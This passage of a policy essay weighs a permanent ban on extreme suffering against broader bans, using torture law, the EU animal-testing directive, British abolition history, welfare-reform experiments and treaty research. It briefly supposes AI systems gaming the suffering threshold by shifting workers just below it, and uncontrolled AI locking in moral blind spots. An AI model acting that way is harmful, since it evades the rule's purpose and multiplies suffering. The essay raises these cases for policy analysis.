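Even if that charge fails in both fields, clause A may still be open to it, because both existing bans are accompanied by rules on lesser harm. The Convention against Torture obliges states to prevent lesser ill-treatment, and other treaties forbid it outright. The European Union directive covers any procedure that may hurt an animal at least as much as inserting a needle. Researchers must avoid live animals where a satisfactory alternative exists, use as few as possible, and choose the method that causes the least pain. Reviewers must weigh the harm to the animals against the expected benefit, and must reassess every project involving severe procedures after it ends. The directive's final goal is to replace animals entirely, so a laboratory can hardly read the upper limit as approval of everything below it.

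These wider duties are weaker than the bans because other aims can override them. A researcher may cause moderate pain if the experiment needs it and promises enough benefit, and a state that fails to punish degrading treatment may argue that the Convention did not require it to. But the wider duties cover many more victims. In 2023 laboratories reported more than four times as many moderate uses of animals as severe ones, and only the wider duties could limit the pain in the moderate cases.

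The two laws differ in how far they let states strengthen protection later. The Convention's savings provisions protect wider laws that states may adopt in future. Article 2 of the EU directive lets a member state keep stricter rules for animals only if they were in force on 9 November 2010, so it gives no basis for new ones. The EU wrote the directive partly to remove differences between national laws that could obstruct trade, which gave it a reason to restrict later additions. A permanent clause A with a provision like Article 2 would fix each country's protection at its level on the day of signing.

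Both bans, and the duties that accompany them, also leave some victims unprotected. The directive excludes ordinary farming, so a hen may suffer on a commercial farm in ways that a laboratory would have to justify. The Convention excludes people tormented by private persons without any official's involvement, although ordinary criminal law usually protects them. Clause A would cover all of these victims if their suffering was extreme, which is an advantage over both bans.

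A stand-alone clause A would protect against suffering just short of extreme less well than either of these bans. In 1978 the European Court ruled that the five techniques were not torture, but Ireland still won its case because the same sentence of the Convention also forbade inhuman and degrading treatment. If the Convention had banned only torture, the court would have had to rule that the United Kingdom had done nothing unlawful to the fourteen men.

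## Whether a first narrow ban helps or hinders wider protection

Someone who supports clause A, the permanent ban on extreme suffering alone, may think it covers too little but expect later laws to cover the rest. The bans on torture and on severe suffering in laboratories don't test this expectation well, because governments adopted wider duties along with them. A better test is a case where the law banned one part of a harm and left the rest lawful for years.

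Supporters who hope for later laws are predicting momentum. They think a narrow ban builds organisations, evidence and moral habits that people can later use to protect more victims. Critics predict complacency. They think a narrow ban satisfies people's consciences, uses up the political will for reform and makes the remaining harm respectable. After a ban, one would expect to see different things in each case:

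| | Momentum | Complacency |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigners | Turn to the remaining harm | Disband or lose supporters |
| Officials who enforce the ban | Gather evidence for wider laws | Vouch for whatever is still legal |
| The public | Objects more to the remaining harm | Believes the victims are now well treated |
| People who profit from the remaining harm | Face new demands | Cite the ban in their own defence |
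| A wider law | Comes sooner than it would have without the ban | Comes later or never |

A narrow ban's effect on when a wider law passes matters most, but it is the hardest to judge because nobody can observe what would have happened without the ban. A wider law may also follow a narrow one that did nothing to bring it about, if the same change in public opinion produced both.

### Why the British campaign began with the slave trade

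Twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London in May 1787 to campaign against the slave trade. The following month, they discussed whether to attack the trade that carried captives from Africa, slavery in the colonies, or both. They feared that attempting both would leave them with neither.

The committee expected that ending either the slave trade or slavery would end the other. It reasoned that planters who could no longer buy captives would have to keep alive the people they already enslaved. They would work and punish them less harshly, take better care of pregnant women and children, and perhaps grant further rights once they saw the benefits. Similarly, if planters treated enslaved people well, those people would have more children, and the planters would no longer need to buy captives brought by ship.

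The committee chose to campaign against the trade for practical reasons. Parliament clearly had the right to regulate commerce, but its right to interfere in the internal affairs of colonies with their own legislatures was doubtful. The navy and customs officers could stop ships, but nobody could make sure planters obeyed a law on their estates. A campaign against the trade also avoided the objection that it attacked the planters' property.

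These are close to the reasons people give for clause A. But the committee targeted a kind of act rather than a level of suffering, and a ship full of captives is much easier to recognise than a degree of pain. The committee also thought its ban would help the people it left out, because enslaved workers would become harder to replace. Clause A has no comparable effect, because a ban on agony doesn't make it more expensive to keep hens or digital workers in moderate misery.

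Granville Sharp, a veteran opponent of slavery, was the only one of the ten members present who wanted to include slavery itself. He raised both hands and told the others that they were guilty before God for excluding people who were already enslaved. They agreed that slavery was also a crime but kept to their plan. Sharp gave way and later signed the committee's papers as its chairman.

When opponents accused the committee of planning to free the slaves, it could now reply that this was not its aim. Thomas Clarkson, another member, was convinced that they could not have succeeded for years, if ever, with the wider aim. He may have been right, although he was judging his own decision.

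### From the 1807 Act to emancipation

Even the narrow aim of ending the slave trade took twenty years. In 1792 campaigners sent Parliament more than 500 petitions, and by one estimate 300,000 people gave up sugar because enslaved people had produced it. The House of Commons voted that year to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords delayed the measure. Parliament finally passed a ban in March 1807. It barred ships from leaving British ports to collect captives after 1 May and prohibited landing captives in the colonies after 1 March 1808.

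The improvement the committee had expected on the plantations mostly did not happen. Enslaved populations shrank in fifteen of twenty island colonies between 1807 and 1823. In Demerara, on the South American mainland, the enslaved population fell by 21% between 1807 and 1834, even though planters brought in people from neighbouring colonies.

The ban did help produce evidence against slavery. From 1813 officials began to register enslaved people, first in Trinidad and then in other colonies, partly to detect illegal imports. The registers showed how fast the enslaved populations were declining, and abolitionists used the figures to argue that slavery was cruel and wasteful. This fits the momentum prediction well. The campaign's organisation was also useful again. *Popular abolitionism in national and regional politics, 1787-1838* (Jones, 1998) describes how the London societies worked through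 networks of provincial correspondents to organise popular support over those fifty years.

However, the movement did not start a major campaign against slavery itself until 1823, sixteen years after the ban. Even then, its new society called only for "mitigation and gradual abolition". Its leader in Parliament, Thomas Fowell Buxton, proposed to improve the treatment of enslaved people at once and to free all children born after a certain date. George Canning, for the government, replaced this with a compromise that the planters' lobby had helped shape. The Jamaica Gleaner (2023) reports that its proposals included an end to the flogging of women.

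This policy, called amelioration, is closer to clause A than the ban on the trade is, because it aimed to remove some of the worst cruelty while leaving slavery in place for the time being. Buxton supported it as a step towards freedom, while John Gladstone, a Liverpool merchant with large plantations in Demerara, supported it as a way to preserve slavery. Gladstone favoured less corporal punishment and better housing and health care, and he had influence with ministers. Lord Bathurst, the colonial secretary, wanted slavery to end, but so gradually that he could put off the date almost indefinitely. Under the new regime, enslaved people complained that they had to work harder, for longer hours and under closer control.

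In August 1823 enslaved people in Demerara rebelled in a revolt centred on Gladstone's own estates. Most planters there concluded that concessions were dangerous. The government had relied on the masters to carry out its reforms, but for years they delayed, evaded the rules and ignored complaints. By 1831 Colonial Office officials had begun to argue for emancipation instead. Parliament passed the Emancipation Act in 1833. According to *British Empire Abolishes Slavery* (Riethmann and Jewell, 2023), it freed about 800,000 people. Many of them had to go on working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

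### Whether the narrow aim sped emancipation

Historians have not settled whether slavery would have ended sooner if the committee had attacked it from the start. They even disagree about amelioration. J. R. Ward judges it largely a success on its own terms, since many planters improved food and health care, though they still punished people often. Christa Dierksheide argues that it could have made slavery harder to abolish if more planters had behaved like Gladstone. Most resisted, so the government had to take stronger measures. Caroline Quarrier Spence thinks that planters led the early reforms, but that after 1823 abolitionists used amelioration as part of a plan to end slavery.

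If Dierksheide is right, the reforms led to emancipation because they failed. Planters who flouted the rules gave abolitionists a steady supply of scandals. This should worry supporters of clause A who expect near-perfect enforcement, because a world that had eliminated agony would produce no such scandals, and the suffering that remained might look orderly and humane.

There is also evidence of complacency, or at least of attempts to encourage it. History in Focus attributes the long delay partly to slaveholders' influence and tactics, including what the scholar Jeffrey Young called "the distracting imagery of benevolent intentions". But slaveholders also used such tactics before 1807, so the ban on the trade can't have caused them all.

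Other causes make it even harder to isolate the effect of the narrow aim. In History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* (2026), James Walvin discusses economic factors and Gelien Matthews discusses the impact of revolts by enslaved people. The historian Christopher Brown, interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, argues that the American Revolution and its aftermath created the conditions for the campaign to arise. A campaign with a wider aim would have faced the same wars, markets and revolts, and nobody knows how it would have fared.

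Anthis and Anthis (2017), in *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*, are more confident. They study social movements in order to advise campaigners against animal farming, and they recommend the committee's approach of seeking a major law that the public will accept more readily than full abolition. They think smaller reforms are likely to cause more momentum than complacency, at least under three conditions:

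- Campaigners present the reform as a step towards ending the whole institution.
- They do not exaggerate how much it helps the victims.
- The industry fails to carry it out fully.

The committee of 1787 did not meet the condition about presentation, since it publicly denied that it was trying to free anyone. Either momentum doesn't require such openness or the campaign succeeded for other reasons. The British case is also only one example, and Anthis and Anthis point out that campaigns in other countries learned from it, so their later successes are weaker evidence than independent successes would be.

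### The dispute over farm animals

Animal advocates have argued for decades about whether narrow reforms help or hinder wider protection. The legal scholar Gary Francione opposes campaigns for better treatment, such as those against battery cages for hens. He argues that they reinforce a "property paradigm" in which an animal's economic value comes before its interests. On this view, a law that regulates how farmers may use hens reinforces the idea that hens exist for farmers to use. Francione and other critics also think that news of reforms leads people to believe farmed animals are better off than they are, which weakens opposition to animal farming.

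People do hold comforting beliefs of this kind. In a 2017 survey, 75% of American adults agreed that the animal products they bought usually came from humanely treated animals, although it is unclear whether reforms contributed to this belief. Criminal law may offer a precedent. Carol and Jordan Steiker argued in 1995 that detailed rules for the death penalty had made jurors more willing to impose it, because the rules reduced their anxiety and sense of responsibility.

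Supporters of reform reply that people take their moral cues from each other. When large companies promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, people learn that others care about hens and may come to care more themselves. Some evidence for this comes from research on gay rights, which found that a Supreme Court ruling in favour of same-sex marriage changed what people thought others approved of. A visible success can also make a huge problem look less hopeless.

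Francione's argument about property applies less directly to clause A than to welfare rules, because clause A would only forbid everyone from doing certain things to animals, not tell anyone how to use them. His argument about false comfort applies fully, since consumers might hear that the law now forbids animal agony everywhere and stop asking about other animal suffering.

### Experiments on complacency and momentum

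Harris, Ladak and Mathur (2022), in *The Effects of Exposure to Information About Animal Welfare Reforms*, tested these claims on 1,520 Americans recruited online. Each participant read a short article, chosen at random, about companies' promises to buy only cage-free eggs, the use of battery cages, or traffic jams. Participants then answered five questions on a seven-point scale about their opposition to animal farming, including whether they would support banning factory farms or slaughterhouses.

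The researchers reported the differences as Cohen's d, which measures the gap between two group averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

| Comparison | Opposition to animal farming | Support for further welfare reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Cage-free article against traffic article | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.15 |
| Battery cage article against traffic article | 0.17 | 0.19 |
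| Cage-free article against battery cage article | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.04 (not significant) |

News of reform therefore did not clearly raise or lower opposition to farming. Compared with the traffic article, the 95% confidence interval for its effect ran from a fall of 0.07 points to a rise of 0.35 on the seven-point scale, so any fall in opposition was probably small, at least in the minutes after reading. News of reform slightly raised support for further reforms, such as better conditions for pigs, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and was only just statistically significant.

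The results also count against the idea that reforms create false comfort. People who had read about cage-free eggs were less likely than the traffic group to believe that farmed animals are treated well, perhaps because they learned from the article that cages exist. The researchers found some evidence that the article worked by making people more optimistic about further change, but this effect was tiny (d = 0.08). Francione's claim about property received slightly more support. Compared with the battery cage article, the cage-free article may have strengthened the belief that animals are there for human use and so weakened opposition, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.076).

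This is the most careful experiment on the subject, but it is weak evidence about a permanent law. Participants read one neutral article and answered immediately. None of them had campaigned for years, won, and then had to decide whether to continue. Complacency after a win would take much longer to appear, and so would momentum from new organisations.

Other studies point in different directions:

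- Harris (2020), in *The Effects of Animal-Free Food Technology Awareness on Animal Farming Opposition*, found that people who read about products such as cultured meat opposed animal farming less than people who read about simpler plant-based foods. This looks like complacency, since a problem that technology will soon solve may seem to need no protest. But the article concerned an invention, not a ban.
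- Krystal C (2016), in *Welfare Reforms and Meat Consumption*, found that people who read about welfare reforms were more likely to say they would eat fewer animal products. The study came from the campaign group Mercy For Animals and used more persuasive articles. It also measured intentions, which people often fail to carry out. In the experiment by Harris, Ladak and Mathur, the articles made no significant difference to such intentions.
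- The economist Jayson Lusk studied supermarket sales in San Francisco and Oakland around California's 2008 vote to ban battery cages. News coverage increased demand for cage-free and organic eggs and reduced demand for other eggs, but total demand for eggs stayed the same. These are real purchases, so they are better evidence than stated intentions, and both sides can use them. Shoppers cared enough to switch to a less cruel product, and then bought as many eggs as before.

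A wider demand can also backfire. In another experiment, messages calling for better treatment of animals and messages calling for a vegan society both weakened people's justifications for eating meat. The welfare messages didn't significantly change what people did, while the vegan messages may have provoked a backlash.

Polls can make support for broad bans look stronger than it is. In several American surveys, about 39–43% of respondents said they would ban slaughterhouses. Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* describes an experiment in which 700 respondents first saw arguments on both sides, and only 7.9% supported a ban. The survey that found majority support for a ban on sentient AI may also overstate support. If support for a broad ban is this thin, there may be little political will for a narrow ban to use up.

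*Key Lessons From Social Movement History*, which draws on case studies of several movements, advises animal advocates to guard against unintended harm from step-by-step reforms, but it acknowledges that some of its recommendations rest on relatively weak evidence. Neither the history nor the experiments support a confident general rule. On this evidence, news of a reform is unlikely to quickly turn people against further reform, but much less is known about what happens over decades.

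### Habits of attention and moral blind spots

Even people who care only about extreme suffering have a reason to worry about complacency towards milder suffering. Vinding suggests that people who ignore mild suffering may get used to ignoring worse suffering too. Actively trying to reduce all suffering would strengthen their commitment, and so slightly reduce the most intense suffering. If Vinding is right, clause A could gradually weaken its own support. For example, inspectors who ignore moderate suffering every day because it is outside their duties might become slower to notice extreme suffering.

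This guess about psychology is plausible, but Vinding relies more on the point that observers often mistake extreme suffering for something milder. The opposite could also happen. Emergency doctors learn to leave minor injuries until later, and this doesn't obviously make them worse at spotting major ones.

Powerful AI could make such habits permanent. Researchers who want AI governance to pay more attention to suffering recently warned about three dangers: people who misuse AI, uncontrolled AI with the wrong goals, and uncontrolled AI that faithfully follows values that give little weight to preventing suffering. They think people have overlooked the third. An AI could do exactly what its makers' society approves of and still cause vast suffering, because that society has moral blind spots. It might also preserve those blind spots and harm many more victims because of them.

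Most people today accept factory farming in practice, even if they tell pollsters otherwise. An AI that learned its values from them would probably accept it too, and might also accept the suffering of digital workers. Clause A would correct this for agony. It might also help with lesser suffering if people kept debating it after adopting the clause, because the AI might then learn that the question was still open. If people lost interest instead, the AI would learn from a society that had considered suffering and banned only the worst of it.

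The warning's remedies are to prioritize preventing suffering, assess how AI systems affect it, keep humans responsibly in control and cooperate internationally around compassionate values. These are much broader than clause A, and some are vague. Human control protects against blind spots only if the humans in charge are willing to have theirs corrected.

### What permanence changes

Momentum helps the victims outside a narrow ban only if people can still widen protection once the ban is fixed. Britain took 26 years to get from the Act of 1807 to the Act of 1833. Suppose that without a narrow ban, a society has a 2% chance each year of adopting wider protection, and that a narrow ban raises this to 3% through momentum or lowers it to 1% through complacency. The chance that wider protection arrives in time depends on how long change remains possible:

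| Time in which change is possible | Complacency (1% a year) | No narrow ban (2% a year) | Momentum (3% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| 26 years | 23% | 41% | 55% |
| 500 years | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If change remains possible for centuries, wider protection will almost certainly arrive whether the narrow ban leads to complacency or momentum. The ban then mainly affects how long victims wait, which averages 100 years with complacency and 33 with momentum. If change is possible for only three years, wider protection will probably fail either way, so people who want it would do better to seek it in the original agreement than to rely on momentum.

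A narrow ban can include terms that prevent later widening. If the planters had accepted the end of the slave trade in return for a permanent promise that Parliament would never interfere with slavery, the ban of 1807 might have passed years earlier, but the Act of 1833 abolishing slavery would have been unlawful. A version of clause A that people can widen but not narrow avoids this problem, though somebody with power still has to want the wider rule.

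Several groups in Britain pushed for a wider ban on slavery. Citizens could organise and petition, Parliament could overrule the colonies, and enslaved people rebelled, which made slavery harder to defend. Hens cannot rebel, and the makers of digital workers could design them never to want to. If a few rulers or AI systems controlled everything by the time digital workers needed protection, free citizens might be unable to act on the workers' behalf.

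Permanence also makes it harder to campaign for a narrow ban as a first step. The committee of 1787 assured its opponents it was not trying to end slavery, but the movement took up that aim 36 years later. Governments that know this history may not believe a similar promise about clause A, which gives them another reason to insist on a permanent guarantee against further restrictions. Campaigners who openly call the ban a first step would meet one of the conditions that Anthis and Anthis set for momentum, but would make these governments even less willing to sign.

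## When a narrow ban protects more, and how bans can be combined

Governments that would refuse a wider ban might still accept clause A, the permanent ban on extreme suffering alone. A could therefore be the better choice even if it covers only a small part of the badness of future suffering. To compare it with clause C, the ban on all avoidable suffering, one can multiply what each ban covers by its chance of working:

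expected protection = moral coverage × chance that people adopt the ban and it holds

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 60% for A and 5% for C. Nobody has measured such chances. Suppose also that C covers everything, although it really leaves out suffering that no one could avoid. C's expected protection is then 5% of the total badness. If extreme suffering makes up a share s of that total, A's expected protection is 0.6 × s, so A protects more when s is greater than 0.05 ÷ 0.6, or about 8.3%.

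In the earlier example of a future with 10¹² beings in moderate suffering and 10⁶ in extreme suffering, extreme suffering makes up 8.3% of the total badness when one extreme case is as bad as about 91,000 moderate ones. A can do better than C at that weight, even though it would need a weight of a million to cover half of the badness.

| Moderate cases that equal one extreme case | Coverage of A | Expected protection from A | Expected protection from C |
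|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.006% | 5% |
| 91,000 | 8.3% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 million | 50% | 30% | 5% |
| 100 million | 99% | 59% | 5% |

However high the weight, A protects at most twelve times as much as C, because its chance of working is only twelve times higher. At a weight of 100, C protects over 800 times as much as A. In percentage points, though, A can be ahead by as much as 55 and C by no more than 5. It is safer to compare the rows one at a time than to average them, because an average again depends on the choice of unit. For example, someone who thinks weights of 100 and 100 million are equally likely might average the percentages and get about 30% for A.

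Hidden cases can remove most of A's advantage even when the weight is very high. Suppose the weight is 100 million and one in 100,000 people who appear to be suffering moderately is in extreme suffering, but officials cannot tell. A then covers only about 9% of the badness in practice, and its expected protection is 5.4%, hardly more than the 5% from C. C protects the hidden victims without anyone having to identify them.

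### If the ban makes moderate suffering grow

These figures assume that A leaves the amount of moderate suffering unchanged. It may grow if people read the ban's silence as permission, or stop campaigning because they think the problem is solved. Let d be this growth as a fraction, so that 0.1 means 10% more moderate suffering. A ban that holds prevents extreme suffering worth s and adds moderate suffering worth d × (1 − s). It does more good than harm only if:

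d < s ÷ (1 − s)

When extreme suffering makes up 10% of the total, an 11% increase in moderate suffering cancels the gain. When it makes up 50%, moderate suffering would have to double.

The limit on d is lower if A must also do better than C. With the same chances as before, d must then stay below (s − 1/12) ÷ (1 − s), which is 83% if extreme suffering is half of the total but only 1.9% if it is a tenth. So even a slight licence effect can make A worse than C while A is still better than no ban.

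A ban can also encourage moderate suffering and then fail to prevent extreme suffering. The 60% chance might be the product of an 80% chance that governments adopt A and a 75% chance that A holds once adopted. If moderate suffering grows as soon as governments adopt A, whether or not it holds, a quarter less growth is enough to cancel the gain. For an extreme share of 50%, the growth needed falls from 100% to 75%.

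Nobody has a good estimate of d. It depends on what people do over decades, and neither the figures on laboratory animals nor the experiments on news of welfare reforms measure that.

People may also replace extreme suffering with suffering just below the threshold. In the example of worker minds whose output depends on their pain, the ban led an AI to replace ten workers at intensity 10 with twelve at slightly less than 9. If each of the twelve suffers half as badly as each of the original ten, the ban removes ten units of badness and adds six, so it reduces badness by only 40% of what its coverage suggests. If this happened everywhere, A would protect more than C only when extreme suffering made up more than about 21% of the total.

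### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats protection as an amount to maximise. Someone who thinks that everyone has a right not to be tortured, which no benefit to others can outweigh, has a reason to support A regardless of how much suffering it covers. Even someone who cares only about results may prefer a firm rule. Vinding argues this for basic liberties in *Reasoned Politics* (2022). Governments that decide case by case whether to suppress speech cannot be trusted to calculate fairly, especially about their opponents, so a strict principle may lead to better outcomes. The same distrust seems justified when officials calculate whether torture is worthwhile.

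Multiplying coverage by a single chance also assumes the ban is as likely to hold where suffering is greatest as anywhere else. Suppose the future is equally likely to be cautious or ruthless, and 90% of expected suffering of each kind lies in the ruthless one. If A is certain to hold in the cautious future and has a 20% chance in the ruthless one, its overall chance is 60%, but it prevents only 28% of expected extreme suffering. If C can hold only in the cautious future, where its chance is 10%, it prevents just 1% of all expected suffering. Both bans prevent much less than the formula predicts, but C's shortfall is proportionally larger. A protects more than C if extreme suffering makes up more than about 3.6% of all expected suffering.

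A broad ban may also forbid good things, such as hard physical training that people value despite the avoidable pain. If losing these things is a third as bad as the suffering C prevents, C's expected benefit falls from 5% to 3.3%, and the break-even share falls to 5.6%.

Finally, campaigners may lose A by asking for C first. They could always try for C and fall back on A if a failed attempt did no damage, but Vinding warns that unrealistic and unpopular demands can delay progress and even provoke a backlash that makes people's values worse. If extreme suffering is half of the total, asking for A alone gives an expected protection of 30%. Trying for C first does better only if A still has more than a 53% chance after C fails. If extreme suffering is only a tenth of the total, A's chance could fall from 60% to 11% before trying for C first became worse than asking for A alone.

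### Whether wider demands lower adherence

Research on treaties gives some evidence about how much a ban's scope affects its chances. NYU CIC's *What Makes International Agreements Work* distinguishes an agreement's breadth (how many problems it deals with) from its depth (how heavy its obligations are). C is broader and deeper than A, because it would apply to nearly every farm and workplace and force many of them to change.

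Mulesky and Sandholtz (2019), in *Do Human Rights Treaty Obligations Matter?*, coded every provision of ten global human rights treaties for strength and precision. In later work on the same treaties, they found that states are less likely to ratify a treaty with more demanding obligations. Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky (2020), in *Reserving Rights*, found that states that do join a treaty are more likely to enter reservations to its more demanding provisions. A reservation exempts a state from a provision or changes its effect, so many governments might sign C but exempt their farms.

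These findings support the claim that A has better chances than C, but they do not show that the difference is as large as 60% versus 5%. None of the ten treaties would have forced governments to transform livestock farming, so the findings may not apply to a demand as large as C.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, compared how many countries had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties by 2006. Treaties with specific numerical targets had about 30% fewer ratifications. Monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference, although many of them may have been too weak to deter countries from joining. Treaties with procedures for settling disputes had 29% more ratifications, and those that offered all members financial or technical assistance had 79% more. The Montreal Protocol on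 the ozone layer combined specific targets, monitoring and enforcement with a fund to help developing countries, and 164 countries had ratified it.

These results are awkward for supporters of A, who value exact wording. A numerical threshold for suffering might put governments off just as emission targets do. Supporters of C could try to win governments over by helping farmers pay for better barns. If this help raised C's chance by 79%, from 5% to about 9%, the break-even share would rise from 8.3% to about 15%. But Bernauer and colleagues could study only treaties that countries had managed to conclude, so they probably underestimate how much demanding terms deter governments, and negotiators might abandon C before anyone could ratify it.

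*Modesty May Pay!* (Finus and Maus, 2008) uses an economic model to show that countries may reduce pollution more in total if they agree on modest targets, because more of them take part. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) uses this idea to compare two climate agreements. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for only 37 countries, whereas 195 signed the Paris Agreement of 2015, which let each choose its own target.

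In Harstad's basic model, a group can have at most 1 + 2/a members, where a is the weight each member gives the others' interests when setting its contribution. If members give each other full weight (a = 1), the contributions are so high that only three countries take part. If the weight is a tenth, 21 countries can take part. Each contributes as much as a member of the group of three, because it has more partners to consider, so the total effort is seven times as large. A less demanding agreement loses this advantage if few other countries matter, or if many would join a demanding one anyway.

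This argument applies less well to a ban on suffering than to pollution. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so more members can make up for a treaty's weaker limits. More signatures on clause A would not help hens in moderate pain, because the clause does not cover them.

A high chance that governments will keep a treaty can also make it seem to achieve more than it does. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, measure a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. They compare treaties to school orchestras that rehearse less but make no more mistakes, because they have switched to easier music. If most governments would sign A because they never intended to cause extreme suffering, the formula overstates what A would prevent.

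Downs and colleagues also show that deeper agreements need stronger punishments. In their model of a trade deal between two countries, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut in tariffs, but even endless punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. C requires much larger changes than A, so it might fail even with the strongest possible punishment.

A ban that is easy to agree on may also be less likely to last. *The Breakdown of International Treaties* argues that treaties are most likely to break down if governments adopted them without a domestic struggle, because no experienced interest groups are ready to defend them. Its examples are investment treaties and the Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court. If A had a 90% chance of adoption but then only a one-in-three chance of lasting, its chance of being adopted and lasting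 would be 30%, and the break-even share would double to about 17%.

### A permanent core with a revisable outer duty

Drafters could make A permanent and, instead of adopting C, add a duty to avoid lesser suffering, which later lawmakers could change. If the duty has a 20% chance of working, the expected protection is 0.6 × s from A plus 0.2 × (1 − s) from the duty, where s is extreme suffering's share of the total. When that share is a tenth, the combination gives 24%, compared with 6% from A alone and 5% from C. When it is half, the combination gives 40%, compared with 30% from A alone.

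The outer duty may reduce support for the core. If extreme suffering is half of the total, the combination remains better than A alone as long as the core's chance stays above 40%. If extreme suffering is nine tenths of the total, the core's chance must stay above about 58%, so almost any loss of support makes the combination worse than A alone.

We have some reason to expect only a small loss. Bernauer and colleagues cite several studies in which treaties with flexible terms or escape clauses attracted more members. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups of states have trouble agreeing on deep cooperation in a first trade agreement, but expect them not to have this trouble in follow-up agreements. If the same holds for bans, negotiators should settle the core first and leave most details of the outer duty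 to later talks. Vinding also favours progressively wider bans on cruel practices.

The outer duty will most likely fail through repeal or neglect. A savings clause would preserve lawmakers' power to protect beings from lesser suffering, but would not make them use it. Drafters could therefore permanently require lawmakers to have some rule on lesser suffering and leave its content open, though a hostile parliament could still pass a rule that protects no one.

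Revising the duty often would also discourage early reform, a problem Harstad describes in climate agreements. A country that has already invested in renewable energy can reduce emissions cheaply, so it tends to get a stricter limit at the next negotiation. Countries that expect this invest less beforehand. Similarly, a country might put off replacing its cages if it expected new talks in five years and thought early reform would bring it heavier duties. Longer intervals between revisions would reduce this problem but leave mistakes in force longer.

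### A safety margin below the threshold

Drafters could also set the legal threshold somewhat below the level of suffering they most want to prevent. Suppose extreme suffering begins at 9 on a scale of 0 to 10, and an inspector's estimates vary around the true value with a standard deviation of one point. If the legal threshold is 9, the inspector will wrongly clear a mind suffering at 9.5 about 31% of the time. A threshold of 7 reduces this to less than 1%, but it also leads to more false findings against people who cause milder suffering. At intensity 6, the inspector would wrongly find a breach in about 16% of cases.

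A margin helps most when a lot of suffering lies just below the extreme level. In the earlier example with a billion such beings, each suffering half as badly as an extreme case, A's coverage fell to 0.2%, so its expected protection would be 0.12%. A margin wide enough to include these beings would raise coverage above 99.9%. Even if the wider ban had only a 40% chance of working, its expected protection would be about 40%.

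The margin resembles the advice of some people who work on s-risks to keep a safe distance from the worst outcomes. They suggest keeping many risk factors fairly low instead of trying to eliminate any one of them, because the factors make each other more dangerous. For example, if vast cruelty requires a sadistic ruler, the silencing of critics, and victims who cannot escape, and each has an independent chance of 20%, the chance of all three occurring together is 0.8%. Halving each chance lowers this to 0.1%, whereas reducing just one from 20% to 5% lowers it to 0.2%.

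A lower pain threshold protects against errors in judging intensity, but it does little to stop rulers from being sadistic or silencing critics. Vinding considers totalitarian governments one of the main risk factors for the worst outcomes, and wants firm protection for free speech partly so that people can speak up about neglected suffering. People free to report on prisons, farms and data centres could often expose cruelty before it became extreme.

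A margin may reduce support for the ban, because it forbids suffering that many people consider tolerable for a good purpose. It is also likely to erode, because once officials know that the drafters were really worried about suffering at 9, they may treat 8 as a technical breach and ask for exceptions. But a margin limits the damage when officials redefine the threshold, as American lawyers did in 2002. Raising the threshold from 7 to 8 still allows no extreme suffering, whereas any increase from 9 would allow some.

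### A temporary ban on artificial minds, followed by clause A

For artificial minds, it may be best to start with a temporary version of clause D, which forbids creating any that might be able to suffer, and later replace it with clause A. Inspectors could hardly enforce clause A for artificial minds today, because they cannot yet measure how intensely a machine suffers. Clause A should apply to humans and animals from the start, since clause D does not cover them.

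*Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* lists four kinds of conditions that could end such a ban: lower risks, better technology, better knowledge, and social changes such as democratic support for another approach. The essay recommends choosing them with the next set of rules in mind. If A comes next, the most important condition is technology that can reliably monitor how artificial minds are faring, because A cannot work without it. Evidence that their lives would be good on average is not enough, since a mostly contented population could include some minds in agony.

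While D lasts, people lose whatever good artificial minds would have brought. The essay mentions one easily overlooked loss. If humanity deliberates at length about its future, it may need to create some digital minds to learn about them or let them take part.

The switch from D to A could come too early or too late. If D expires on a fixed date before reliable tests exist, A will protect artificial minds in law but not in practice. If D continues until the tests exist, it may become permanent because nobody manages to develop them. The essay suggests stricter conditions for ending D if the switch would be hard to reverse, and a way to adjust the conditions as evidence changes. People could reverse the switch by forbidding the creation of more digital minds and protecting existing ones, but by then the companies that own those minds might be powerful enough to prevent this.

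The parties should therefore agree to both bans at the beginning but delay the start of A for artificial minds. If they negotiate A only when D ends, one of them may already be so powerful that it gains nothing from accepting a limit.

### Duties graded by severity

A single threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. If the penalty is 100 for causing suffering at 9 or above and zero below that, a company that reduces its workers' pain from 9.1 to 8.9 escapes the penalty and has no legal reason to reduce the pain further. A graded law could forbid extreme suffering without exception, allow severe suffering only under licence when no alternative exists, and require people to avoid moderate suffering when they can do so cheaply. If the penalties for breaches at the three levels were 100, 60 and 20, a company that reduced its workers' suffering to just below the extreme level would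 still face a penalty of 60 unless it had a licence.

Graded duties could also differ between countries. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) shows why this may help. If eleven countries vote on one pollution limit for all of them, the limit preferred by the sixth most willing to reduce pollution wins. If only the five most willing countries take part, the third country's stricter limit wins, so admitting the other six weakens the agreement. In Gilligan's model, this trade-off between wider membership and stricter limits disappears if members can have different limits.

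It makes sense for countries to have different limits on moderate suffering, because a poor country may need more time to replace cages. The limit on extreme suffering should be the same for every country, since a weaker one would allow some countries to torture.

The main drawback of a graded law is complexity. Courts have to draw several lines instead of one, and if they cannot measure the intensity of suffering, they will often put cases in the wrong grade. Each added duty may also deter some governments from joining, as Mulesky and Sandholtz's results suggest. Because severe suffering can be licensed, officials who want to torture a prisoner can describe the suffering as merely severe and apply for a licence. Drafters could reduce this danger by making only the ban on extreme suffering permanent, and by requiring courts to put doubtful cases in the higher grade.
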